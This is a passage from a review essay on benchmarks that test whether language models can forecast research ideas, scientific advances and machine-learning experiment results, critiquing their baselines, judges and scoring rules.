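The same doubt applies to the gain from summaries, since every model in the table with a breadth rating wrote broader ideas with Summary than with Direct. But breadth is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because choosing better evidence also seems to help in itself. A third method selects up to 20 earlier papers for their relevance to recent work. With it, GPT-4.1's ideas were only slightly broader than with Direct (1.87 compared with 1.08), yet Hit@5 rose from 0.487 to 0.696.

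Extreme vagueness can also lower the score. The forecaster that Li and colleagues trained produced the broadest ideas of all, at 7.98, but its Hit@5 was only 0.545. Its ideas had a median of four words describing the approach, probably because a conversion step had removed much of the detail, and this left the judge little to match.

### How far the judges agree

GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, assigned the scores above. Li and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B judge the same forecasts. On GPT-4.1's Summary ideas, the two judges agreed on 95% of idea-paper pairs, but high agreement is easy to reach because most pairs are obvious failures. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54.

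Switching judges raised some scores and lowered others. GPT-4.1's Hit@5 with Summary rose from 0.756 under the first judge to 0.822 under the second, while the trained forecaster's fell from 0.545 to 0.296. The second judge returned no usable ratings for 72 of the trained forecaster's 624 episodes, which can account for at most 0.12 of the 0.25 drop.

The specificity threshold matters even more. When Li and colleagues required a rating of 3 for the same five ideas per topic, Qwen3.5-9B's Hit@5 with Summary (the share of episodes counted as successes) fell from 0.532 to 0.050 under the first judge and from 0.498 to 0.191 under the second.

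Human labels do not resolve the question either. In an earlier version of the experiment, eight annotators labelled 340 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.135). They accepted about 46% of the judge's matches, but the judge had identified only about 4% of the pairs they considered matches. Their instructions were shorter than the judge's, so some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the task.

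In an even earlier study, one expert accepted 36 of 40 matches, but had seen the judge's reasons first. Li and colleagues consider that figure too optimistic.

### A fair baseline for written ideas

IdeaForecastBench has no statistical baseline. All 21 systems that Li and colleagues compare use a language model to write the ideas, so the results show how the systems compare with each other but not whether any of them beats a simple rule.

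To produce the written equivalent of a persistence forecast, a program could take the five newest papers in a topic, have a language model rewrite each one as an idea with a title, rationale and approach, and submit these as forecasts. A most-popular-item rule would instead group recent papers by theme and use a typical paper from each of the five largest groups. The rewritten ideas should be about as broad as the forecasts they compete with, because otherwise vaguer entries would again have an advantage.

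Some evidence suggests that such rules would do well. One system groups earlier papers into themes and has the model write ideas for the most active ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, 47% of its titles repeated a title it had already used, often because neighbouring cutoffs share much of their history. It still found a match in 74.5% of episodes, though it often submitted fewer than five ideas.

Suppose, for illustration, that resubmitted papers matched in 60% of episodes. Based on the failure rates, GPT-4.1 with Summary would then have a skill score of 1 − 0.244/0.40, or 0.39. With Direct, its score would be −0.28, which is worse than copying. Until someone runs the baseline, we can't tell which of the published scores reflect real foresight.

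A second check, for vagueness, would have the judge also compare each idea with papers from the four months before the cutoff. If an idea matches three of the last 300 papers before the cutoff and three of the first 300 after it, it describes what the field was already doing. If it matches none of the earlier papers but three of the later ones, it anticipated a change.

### Reconstructing a paper from its sources

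*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes simple rules as baselines for most of its tasks. It uses about 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025, with the first year for training and the second for testing forecasts. The first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, had four tasks: predicting who will work together, which earlier papers they will build on, what their new paper will say, and how many citations it will receive in its first year. A later revision added forecasts of which papers will be cited together and how each topic's share of papers will change.

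| Task | Best simple rule | Best AI system | Share of the gap to a perfect score closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators (nDCG) | Past co-authorship, 0.40 | Autoresearch, 0.49 | 15% |
| Earlier papers to build on (nDCG) | The team's past citations, 0.10 | Autoresearch and GPT-5 agent, 0.15 | 6% |
| Title and abstract (LACER, 1 to 10) | Resubmit one key reference, 4.31 | GPT-5 agent, 5.86 | 27% |
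| Citations in the first year (average error) | None reported | Autoresearch, 4.31 | – |
| Papers cited together (nDCG) | Past joint citations, 0.12 | Autoresearch, 0.38 | 30% |
| Change in topic shares (R²) | Growth based on authors' standing, 0.17 | None tested | – |

nDCG scores a ranked list, giving more credit for right answers near the top, and a perfect score is 1. R² is the share of the variation between topics that a forecast explains. The GPT-5 agent is OpenAI's GPT-5 with tools for searching the earlier literature.

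In the first version, a simple rule performed best on one of the four tasks. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), an announcement by the Allen Institute for AI, which led the project, reports that counting past joint papers predicted collaborators better than all the more complex methods. In the revision, the rule did worse than Autoresearch, a procedure in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, spends twelve hours writing and testing forecasting programs on the training data.

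The language model's final program for predicting collaborators builds on a simple count of joint papers. It counts co-authors on an author's 45 most recent papers, adds their co-authors with less weight, and favours people who have published recently. The language model thus designed a better statistical forecast, much as MiroGraph's models designed features for link prediction. Ajith and colleagues separated the results of some methods by whether the collaborators had worked together before, and those methods almost never identified first-time collaborators. A simple count of joint papers cannot identify them either.

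Ajith and colleagues report no simple baseline for predicting citations, but a rough one can be calculated from their data. Papers in the test year averaged 5.77 citations, so predicting zero for every paper would give an average error of 5.77. Autoresearch's average error of 4.31 is about a quarter lower. Predicting the median count for every paper would do at least as well as predicting zero, so Autoresearch improves on the best constant forecast by at most about a quarter.

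The topic forecasts use simple rules, with no AI system to compare them with. Extending each topic's monthly trend in a straight line explained 15% of the variation in how topic shares changed. A rule that gave more weight to topics whose authors had a strong citation record explained 17%. For pairs of topics, the straight-line method did best, explaining 19% of the variation.

### Is the generated paper better than a copy?

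Writing the title and abstract is the task closest to forecasting ideas. The model receives the papers that most influenced the real paper. A judge then compares the model's abstract with the real one on the LACER scale, where a paraphrase of the real abstract scores 10. In one case, the real paper's method detected unanswerable questions using a direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The GPT-5 agent proposed almost the same method and scored 9. GPT-4o, an older model, proposed a general framework for handling false assumptions in questions and scored 4.

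The references gave strong hints. They included one paper on finding unanswerability in models' hidden states and another on linear structure in how models represent truth. A real forecaster wouldn't know which references a future paper will build on, so this task measures how well a model can reconstruct a paper from its sources.

Ajith and colleagues include the kind of baseline that IdeaForecastBench lacks. They submit one of those references, chosen at random, as the forecast. This baseline scored 4.31, higher than two smaller open models trained on the first year's papers (4.03 and 3.99). GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than the baseline, at 4.71, while GPT-5 reached 5.64. The comparison is fair because the baseline uses the same privileged information as the models.

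In the examples shown to the judge, a typical reference scores 1, but in practice the judge gave references more than 4. Without the copied-reference baseline, a score of 5.64 out of 10 would therefore look like much more progress than it is.

GPT-5 was both the best forecaster and the judge. On a sample of 1,000 papers, it scored its own abstracts 1.36 points higher than the copied references and 0.92 higher than GPT-4o's. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged the same sample, these leads shrank to 0.60 and 0.12. Ajith and colleagues stress that the two judges rank the systems in a similar order, and GPT-5 beats copying under both. The size of its advantage is much less certain, and GPT-5 may favour text that resembles its own.

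### A simulated year of research

Ajith and colleagues also ran the tasks in sequence, starting from the literature of October 2024 and simulating each day of the following year. For each day, their program sampled a realistic number of papers to generate, about 250, chose a team and references for each, and had GPT-5 write the title and abstract. The new papers joined the literature so that later ones could build on them. The researchers ran the simulation six times.

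The simulated papers were less varied than the real papers of the same months. They also became less novel over the year compared with all earlier papers, including simulated ones. Most of this decline disappeared when they were compared only with real papers from before the simulation. The later simulated papers were therefore about as far from older research as the earlier ones, but they increasingly resembled other simulated papers.

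Ai2 attributes the problem to the writing step, because the simulated teams and references were more varied than real ones. That is plausible, but the program also predicted the teams and references poorly, using methods that scored only 0.28 and 0.11 in the separate tests. GPT-5 may have resorted to general themes because it was given references that no real team would combine.

There is also a statistical reason to expect narrow results. A forecast of the most likely temperature for each day of next July will vary much less than the real temperatures. Similarly, a model that writes the most likely paper for each team can produce reasonable individual forecasts and still miss the unusual papers. If researchers took their ideas from such a system, real research might become narrower too.

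Summary statistics can make a simulation look more realistic than it is. Ajith and colleagues measured how often a paper's references cite one another, and by this measure the simulation appeared to become more realistic over time. This happened because simulated papers had linked earlier papers that were previously unconnected, and later simulated papers cited the same groups again.

### Training a model on what came next

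Later papers can be used to train models as well as to score ideas. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,823 examples built from 2024 papers at three large machine-learning conferences. Each example pairs a research question and up to five earlier papers with a proposal that a language model reconstructed from the published paper. The examples also include step-by-step reasoning, from a gap in earlier work to a method and then to experiments.

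They tested the trained models on 819 questions from 2025 papers. A program retrieves the ten 2025 papers closest to each proposal, a judge rates how well each paper agrees with the proposal, and the highest rating becomes the proposal's score.

| Model | Prompting only | After training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 | 65.3 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 66.5 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.0 | 69.7 | 10.6% |

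The largest relative gain, 10.6%, equals 6.7 points. For that model, training on the proposals alone added 2.1 points, and the staged reasoning added the other 4.6. Two systems that use more elaborate methods to generate research ideas scored lower than ordinary prompting, though neither was designed for forecasting.

Performance depends heavily on the research question. Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.6 when given only the question, almost as high as when it also had the earlier papers, and only 51.3 when given the papers alone. But each question comes from a paper that did not yet exist at the cutoff. Wang and colleagues worded the questions to hide the paper's solution, but a model that sees them still learns what researchers went on to ask, which is valuable information about the future.

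Three graduate students also compared pairs of proposals. The trained model's proposals won 25 times, tied 10 times and lost 25 times against proposals reconstructed from published papers. Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals. One, a new prompting method, raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%. These results suggest that the proposals are useful, but they don't measure how well the proposals predict what the field will do.

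The study compares its models only with other language-model systems. A fair simple baseline would be to rewrite the supplied paper closest to the question as a proposal. This might score well, because taking the highest of ten ratings favours proposals that resemble many papers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score rewards mainstream and incremental work. The 10.6% gain shows that training improves agreement with later papers, but some of the gain could come from learning to write typical conference proposals.

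### Working backwards from a result

*SciPaths* (Chamoun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task by giving a model a contribution that later researchers built on, such as a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions about images, and asking what had to exist before anyone could make it. Experts wrote 262 answers, each taking 45 to 60 minutes.

The scoring method limits the reward for vagueness. Each predicted prerequisite can match at most one on the expert's list, so a broad answer such as "better training data" can still earn credit, but only once. Guessing more often does not help much either. GPT-5 Mini listed the most prerequisites, 9.5 per contribution, but found only 16% of the experts' items.

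The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.189 under a strict judge and 0.330 under a more lenient one. Even with the finished paper to read, it matched the experts with an F1 of only about 0.60 under the strict judge, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. It found 46% of the existing models that a contribution started from but only 12% of the core methods. Models can often name a well-known resource but rarely work out the specific technique that made a result possible.

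Chamoun and colleagues report no statistical baseline for this task, but their 2,444 additional examples, which a language model produced, could provide one. A program would list the most common prerequisites among similar examples for each type of contribution. For a new dataset, these might be a source of raw text and a labelling scheme. If this list included most of the resources that Gemini named, little of Gemini's score would depend on reasoning about the particular contribution.

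### Judging papers and researchers

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks models' answers against public records, so no judge is needed. The questions include which of four papers will be cited most, what award a paper will receive, and which field a professor will work in next. Another set concerns benchmark scores. Models answer either directly or as agents that can search files of earlier records.

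Access to the files raised accuracy from almost zero to about two thirds on the questions about professors and by about ten percentage points on citations, but made little difference on awards. Ye and colleagues present these gains as benefits of using tools, but the direct answers were given without access to the professors' publication histories. A persistence rule could use the same files to predict that each professor will stay in the field of their recent papers. Comparing the agent with this rule would show how much the agent adds to the records.

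Papers in the award questions fall into four levels, so always choosing the most common level would be right at least 25% of the time. On 122 papers from 2025, five of the eleven models scored below 25% when they worked as agents. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 33.6%. Ye and colleagues don't report how many papers received each award, so even the best model may have done worse than always choosing the most common level.

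## Predicting whether and when a scientific advance will arrive

Forecasts of dated advances are easier to check than written ideas, because the month a result first appeared is usually on record. CUSP, which tests such forecasts, covers 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines, including 1,234 in biology and 1,141 in AI. Wu and colleagues took the natural science events from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI events from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards.

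GPT-4o turned each abstract into questions, leaving out any names coined in the paper. xAI's Grok-3 then rejected questions that misstated the abstract or were too vague to check, leaving 17,429 questions.

### One advance, four kinds of question

One of the events concerns GLM-4.5, a Chinese language model described in an August 2025 paper. The training data for DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model, ends in July 2024, so it could not have included information about GLM-4.5.

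The yes/no question asked whether, by August 2025, a method with fewer than 355 billion parameters would reach 70% on a test of using software tools, 91% on a mathematics competition and 64% on a test of repairing code. R1 correctly predicted yes, with 70% confidence. It also matched the recorded answer, no, on an altered version that required more than GLM-4.5 achieved.

The multiple-choice question offered four technical routes to the result. R1 correctly picked a design in which only part of the network runs for each input. Its predicted date, July 2026, was 11 months too late.

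An open-ended question describes a problem and asks for a method that could solve it by the target month, with a plan for building it. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model with web search, gives each answer separate scores from 0 to 10 for how closely it matches the paper's actual approach, how specific it is, how novel it is and how feasible it is. An answer that names anything released after the cutoff gets no credit. In one case, the paper's method planned whole software projects as a graph of functions, files and data flows. GPT-5.4 proposed something very similar and scored 8 for match, 6 for specificity, 6 for novelty and 8 for feasibility, an average of 7.

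### What the models got right

The table gives the results for all events, including those from before each model's cutoff.

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open answer (0–10) | Date score (0–1) | Average lateness, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.9% | 81.9% | 5.04 | 0.241 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.3% | 72.4% | 3.99 | 0.239 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.1% | 59.4% | 4.18 | 0.288 | 17.9 |
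| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.26 | 0.178 | 35.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.8% | 47.1% | 3.86 | 0.300 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.49 | 0.500 | 4.9 |

GPT-5.4 correctly answered 79.2% of the multiple-choice questions and 49.1% of the yes/no questions about events after its August 2025 cutoff. The dates it predicted were 9.5 months late on average, and its date score was 0.270.

Every model clearly beats the 25% expected from guessing on multiple choice. But the question assumes that someone will achieve the result, and the right approach is among the four options. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for predicting the outcomes of experiments, also finds that models are more reliable on multiple-choice questions than on free-form versions of the same items. The wording of the options could also help the models, because GPT-4o condensed the correct one from a real method and invented the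 other three. A useful baseline would be a model that sees the four options without the question. If it scored 50%, much of the models' lead over guessing would not come from forecasting.

Judging by the open answers, much of the multiple-choice score may depend on seeing the options. GPT-5.4 averaged 6.21 for specificity but only 3.30 for matching the paper's approach, which the scoring guide describes as roughly the right area with key specifics missing. The other five models scored between 2.06 and 2.31 for matching. The overall score of 5.04 combines this one measure of foresight with three measures of how good the proposal sounds. The judge is also unreliable on individual answers. Its scores for 60 answers had a correlation of only 0.34 with three researchers' ratings.

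### Why "always No" beats the models

Always answering "no" to the yes/no questions gets 57.03% right, more than any of the six models. GPT-5.4 gets 49.9% right, which gives it a skill score of about −0.17 relative to that baseline.

The 57.03% comes from how Wu and colleagues built the test. Of the 6,411 yes/no questions, 2,755 describe a real result and 3,656 are altered versions whose recorded answer is no. The share would have been 50% if equal numbers of each had passed the checks. It doesn't measure how often proposed advances succeed, because every event in CUSP is an advance that succeeded.

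The same imbalance affects the comparison between models. Wu and colleagues describe the yes/no score as the average of a model's accuracy on real claims and its accuracy on altered claims, but their tables show that they pooled all the questions. Pooling favours models that tend to answer no.

| Model | Right on real claims | Right on altered claims | Pooled | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
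| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 39.7% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93.2% | 9.2% | 45.3% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 70.0% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 76.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6% | 77.6% | 51.8% | 47.6% |

When real and altered claims are weighted equally, always answering "No" scores 50%, and GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 narrowly beat it. GPT-4o drops from first place to fifth. LLaMA 3.3 answers "Yes" for more than 90% of claims, whether real or altered, so its answers give almost no information about which claims are real.

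The altered questions make it hard for any forecaster to do much better than always answering No. One real claim was that by October 2025 a thin film would block electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels at a thickness of one micrometre and about 80 at 1.9 micrometres. The altered version changed these figures to 75 and 85 decibels. A materials scientist in 2024 might sensibly have given the real claim a 30% chance and the altered one 20%, and so answered No to both. Her answers would score the same as "always No", though she would get some credit under the Brier score for rating the real claim higher.

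Four of the six models answered yes slightly more often to altered claims than to real ones. This may be partly due to the wording. The real claim about the film also required it to work with USB drives and flexible diodes. The altered claim dropped that condition, so it was easier to satisfy in one respect.

Some of the recorded answers may also be wrong. Grok-3 checked that the abstract no longer supported the altered claim, but did not check whether anyone had achieved the claimed result. For example, one paper in *Science* found that in certain catalysts, interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effects of the oxide underneath. The altered question added "for particle sizes below 2 nm". GPT-5.4 found the paper by web search and answered yes. Wu and colleagues count this as an error because the model overlooked the added condition, but the abstract does not mention a size limit, so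 it does not show whether the finding holds below 2 nm.

The models' overconfidence is a clearer failure. All six were overconfident on yes/no questions. GPT-5.4, for example, was 70% confident on average but got half of its answers right. On multiple choice, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well calibrated, with average confidence within about three percentage points of their accuracy, but the other four were overconfident by 30 points or more.

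### Why one fixed date beats the models

CUSP scores a date by how many months *d* it is from the true one, in either direction:

$$\text{Date score} = e^{-0.1d}$$

An exact answer scores 1, an error of three months 0.74, one year 0.30 and two years 0.09. R1's date for GLM-4.5 was 11 months late, which scores 0.33.

Wu and colleagues compare each model with a rule that predicts the same date for every event, the average date of the events after that model's cutoff. For GPT-5.4, the rule scores 0.857 and the model scores 0.270. Nobody could have used the rule in August 2025, because the average is computed from the events' actual dates.

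Hindsight about the average gives the baseline only a small advantage, though. Only seven months of events, September 2025 to March 2026, fall after GPT-5.4's cutoff. If the events are spread evenly, a forecaster who always guesses December 2025, the middle month, is never more than three months off and scores 0.85, nearly as much as the baseline. The rule is so strong because it relies on knowing that the test ends in March 2026. The same rule does worse over longer windows, scoring 0.733 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose cutoff is January 2025, and 0.578 for GPT-4o, whose October 2023 cutoff leaves all 27 months of the test in the window.

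The closing date also makes unbiased forecasts look late. If each advance is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 24 months, a good forecaster would name month 12 for each. A test that closes after seven months includes only the advances that came early, in month four on average, so the forecaster appears eight months late. Wu and colleagues interpret the late dates as a bias in the models, but a test that leaves out advances still to come would make forecasts look late even if the models were unbiased. On one prospective question, about when AI would pass a score on a benchmark of computer use, every model named too late a month, which is consistent with the bias they report.

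GPT-5.4 still did badly. With events spread evenly over the seven months, always answering "one year after the cutoff" would score 0.46, and any fixed delay of up to about 16 months would beat GPT-5.4's 0.270. On a sample of 500 events from before and after its cutoff, the model's dates were wrong by an average of 38.8 months, more than twice its average lateness of 17.4 months on the full set. Many of its dates must therefore have been far too early.

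LLaMA 3.3 has the best date score in the first table and the worst multiple-choice score. Its predicted dates cluster around mid-2025, only a few months after the average event, so they resemble those of the fixed-date rule. Its date score of 0.500 is therefore weak evidence that it can predict when particular advances will arrive.

### A baseline that uses only earlier data

A fair baseline needs a list of possible advances written before anyone knew which would succeed. Researchers could collect 200 specific goals from papers and grant proposals of January 2024 and follow them until August 2025. Suppose 10 were reached within three months, 30 within seven and 60 within eighteen. The baseline for a similar list drawn up in August 2025 would then give each goal a 5% chance within three months, 15% within seven and 30% within eighteen.

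The language model would give probabilities for the same goals and months, and the Brier score would compare its forecasts with the baseline's. The comparison would include goals that nobody reached, which removes the false lateness described above. For benchmark records, the baseline could instead extend the pace of earlier records. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) applies the same forecasting protocol to an automated detector and eight research funders.

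An easier fix would be to keep CUSP's existing questions but tell the models that every event happened between their cutoff and March 2026. This would give them the information that makes the fixed-date rule so strong. A model that still scored below 0.85 would offer no improvement over always guessing the middle month.

### Searching the web before and after the cutoff

Poor forecasts could also result from missing information. To check this, Wu and colleagues let models search the web for 500 events, with the search either unrestricted or limited to material from before the training cutoff. The scores below cover only the events after each model's cutoff (123 for GPT-5.4, 381 for DeepSeek R1 and 286 for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

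| Model and task | No search | Search up to the cutoff | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | | | |
| Yes/no | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Multiple choice | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Date score | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | | | |
| Yes/no | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Multiple choice | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Date score | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | | | |
| Yes/no | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
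| Multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Date score | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

In these results, earlier information does not consistently improve forecasts, although Wu and colleagues write that it does. When GPT-5.4 could search earlier material, it did slightly worse on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, though neither drop is statistically significant. Its open answers improved slightly, from 5.06 to 5.29. The only statistically significant changes in the table are R1's gains on multiple-choice and date questions.

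Wu and colleagues call the difference between results with restricted and unrestricted search the forecasting gap. For GPT-5.4's date predictions, the gap is 0.44, about six times the gain from restricted search. But unrestricted search can find the published paper, and looking up an answer will nearly always beat predicting it. Even an ideal forecaster would therefore leave a gap, though nobody knows how large.

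The yes/no scores remain low even when the answer can be looked up. On events from before its cutoff, GPT-5.4 scored 0.49 without search and 0.61 with unrestricted search, but 0.97 on multiple choice. Across the whole sample, with unrestricted search, the older GPT-4o scored 0.78 on yes/no questions and GPT-5.4 scored 0.60. GPT-5.4's low scores therefore seem to result largely from how it handles altered details, such as the added particle size, and much less from the future being unknowable.

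Another way to hide later knowledge is to train a model only on old texts. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), describes two attempts. Michael Hla trained a model on material from before 1900 and gave it observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to light quanta, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without explaining anything. Nick Levine and colleagues used a 1930 cutoff and found that their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later knowledge can still enter the training data because historical documents often carry wrong dates and digitisation adds further errors.

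### Is AI easier to forecast than other sciences?

The models predict the dates of advances in AI much more accurately than those in other fields, but they show no similar advantage for AI on the other questions. The figures here are averages over the six models and all events.

| Field | Date score | Multiple choice | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.461 | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| Medicine | 0.285 | 57.2% | 51.3% |
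| Biology | 0.264 | 64.1% | 50.5% |
| Physics | 0.222 | 62.1% | 47.2% |
| Chemistry | 0.187 | 49.8% | 46.3% |

The date scores don't necessarily show that models can predict the pace of AI research. The true dates in every field fall in the same 27 months, so a model that predicts every AI advance within a year and every chemistry advance within five will score better in AI, even if it can't tell which advances come first. LLaMA 3.3, which tends to predict mid-2025, scores 0.554 in AI and 0.447 in chemistry, a much smaller difference than between GPT-5.4's scores of 0.473 and 0.117. A better test would check whether, within one field, models predict earlier dates for the advances that came earlier.

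Questions about AI benchmarks are a partial exception on yes/no, with the six models averaging 64% right. They are plausibly easier to judge because leaderboard records follow each other closely enough to show a trend. But there are only about 59 such questions, and they are the best-scoring of many small groups of AI questions, some of which would score well by luck. Models can also be overconfident even when they can see the records. GPT-5.4, using unrestricted search, found that the top score on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test, had reached about 85%. It answered that a system would pass 90% by June 2025, but the recorded answer was no.

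On multiple choice, the differences between fields shrink for the strongest model. GPT-5.4 scores between 77% and 90% in every discipline.

### People given the same evidence

Wu and colleagues also tested people on 100 AI events, giving them the evidence GPT-4o had found by restricted search. They answered 73.0% of yes/no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67.0% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 40.0%. Their date score was 0.65, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o.

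These results suggest that GPT-4o missed useful information in the evidence, but the comparison favours the people because they took part after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any event they recognised, but this relied on them to notice and admit it, and it did not remove their general knowledge of the period. Someone who has never seen a particular paper may still remember roughly how well AI systems could write code in 2025, whereas GPT-4o's training data stops in October 2023.

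GPT-4o is also a poor stand-in for stronger models. GPT-5.4, without search, correctly answered 81.7% of the full set of multiple-choice questions about AI, compared with 67.0% for people, although the two sets of questions differ and many of the events happened before the model's training cutoff. It got only 46.4% of the yes/no questions about AI right. A fair comparison would ask people and current models about events that have not happened yet.

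GPT-5.4, the newest model in CUSP, is far behind the best models of late 2026. A talk hosted by OpenAI describes a test of the later GPT-5.5, in which Gabriel Manso, a doctoral student at MIT, drew questions and premises from 260 recent papers in seven fields and checked both the model's answers and its reasoning. GPT-5.5 did better in quantum physics than in general relativity. The test measures whether the model can work out a new result from a given question and premises, not whether it can predict if or when researchers will reach one.

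## Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

Every advance in CUSP had already succeeded, but a laboratory deciding what to run next has a list of untested ideas. A forecast could help it skip an experiment when it has only a description of the idea, or stop one early when it also has the first measurements.

### Which of two ideas will score higher

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well forecasters could pick the better of two methods before an experiment was run. A language model drew pairs of methods from conference papers, summarised each method without its results, and recorded which one won on more benchmarks. Both results in a pair come from the same paper, because different papers often use different settings. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers, and the share of wrong labels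 they found fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the fourth.

This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The forecasting system runs on GPT-4.1, which has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and each test pair includes at least one method published after that date. The system searches for earlier papers on similar methods, summarises them and then chooses between the two methods.

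Without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), GPT-4.1 chose correctly 51.9% of the time, and stronger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did about the same or slightly better. After fine-tuning on the 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which suggests that the pairs contain no easy pattern that any model could learn.

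The scoring rule may somewhat understate how well the untuned models predict. Each model answers every question twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and conflicting answers count as wrong. Picking a method at random each time would score 25%, while picking one at random once and giving it both times would score 50%. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, its score of 51.9% would mean it was right on 65% of the rest. Some of the gain from fine-tuning could therefore come from more consistent answers.

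Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing. On 45 pairs, the majority vote of the five was right 22 times (48.9%) and the system 29 times (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the scores were known, reached 60%. The system's score has a 95% interval of about 50% to 77%, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that it does better than chance, and the result on the full test set is much stronger evidence.

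A model could also reach 77% by following superficial cues, such as preferring longer descriptions. To check this, Wen and colleagues split the test pairs by whether a cue pointed to the winner or the loser. Accuracy hardly depended on which method was newer, and the system slightly favoured longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing method's description reduced accuracy only a little. A language model then proposed hundreds of other cues, of which 289 were usable. On average, the system scored 81.3% where the cue favoured the winner and 68.5% where it favoured the loser. The system seems to rely on some of these cues, or on something correlated with them, but one that relied on a single cue alone would have scored close to zero where that cue favoured the loser.

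These checks do not replace a comparison with a baseline such as "pick the newer method". The recency check shows that the system does not simply follow this rule, but the rule would still beat the system's 77% accuracy if newer methods won 80% of the time.

A smaller test avoids the bias towards published successes. It uses 33 comparisons from an earlier study in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each new idea, whether or not it worked. None of the results had appeared online. The system was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6%), with an interval of about 47% to 78%. Each comparison is between a new idea and an existing method, so the baseline is the accuracy of always picking the new idea or always picking the existing method, whichever is higher. Wen and colleagues do not report this baseline.

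### How much an idea will change a score

To decide whether a method is worth running, researchers need to know how much it would improve results, as well as whether it beats an alternative. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict how much a change to a solution would alter its score. They used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset, and started each from a middling solution. Three language models proposed changes, wrote the code and ran it. The researchers asked for improvements in half of the cases, and in the other half for changes that sound reasonable but should make the score worse. They analysed 269 of the 288 ideas, excluding those with failed runs or unusable predictions.

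The forecaster sees the task, the current code and score, the idea, and the exact code change, then predicts the new score. To combine tasks with different metrics, the study divides each score change by the standard deviation (σ) of the actual score changes on that task.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Estimated skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.46 |
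| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.08 |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. Opus 5.5's predictions explain about half of the variance in the actual changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, the idea that a model ranks highest gives, on average, a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5.

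The study includes no statistical baseline, but the obvious one is persistence, which here means predicting that the score will not change. The last column contains estimates of the skill score, based on squared errors and calculated from the published R² and slope. They assume that the fitted line passes through zero, as it nearly does. Opus 5.5's squared error is about 54% of that of the persistence forecast. All five models beat persistence, though Kimi K3 does so only slightly.

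A useful baseline for predicting direction is to assume that each idea worked as the model that proposed it intended, which would have been right about 74% of the time. The proposals did not reveal whether that model was trying to help or harm the score, but Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra still beat the baseline, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 fell short. Many of the errors concern changes smaller than 0.25σ, whose direction may depend on how the data happened to be split. Every model does better when these changes are excluded.

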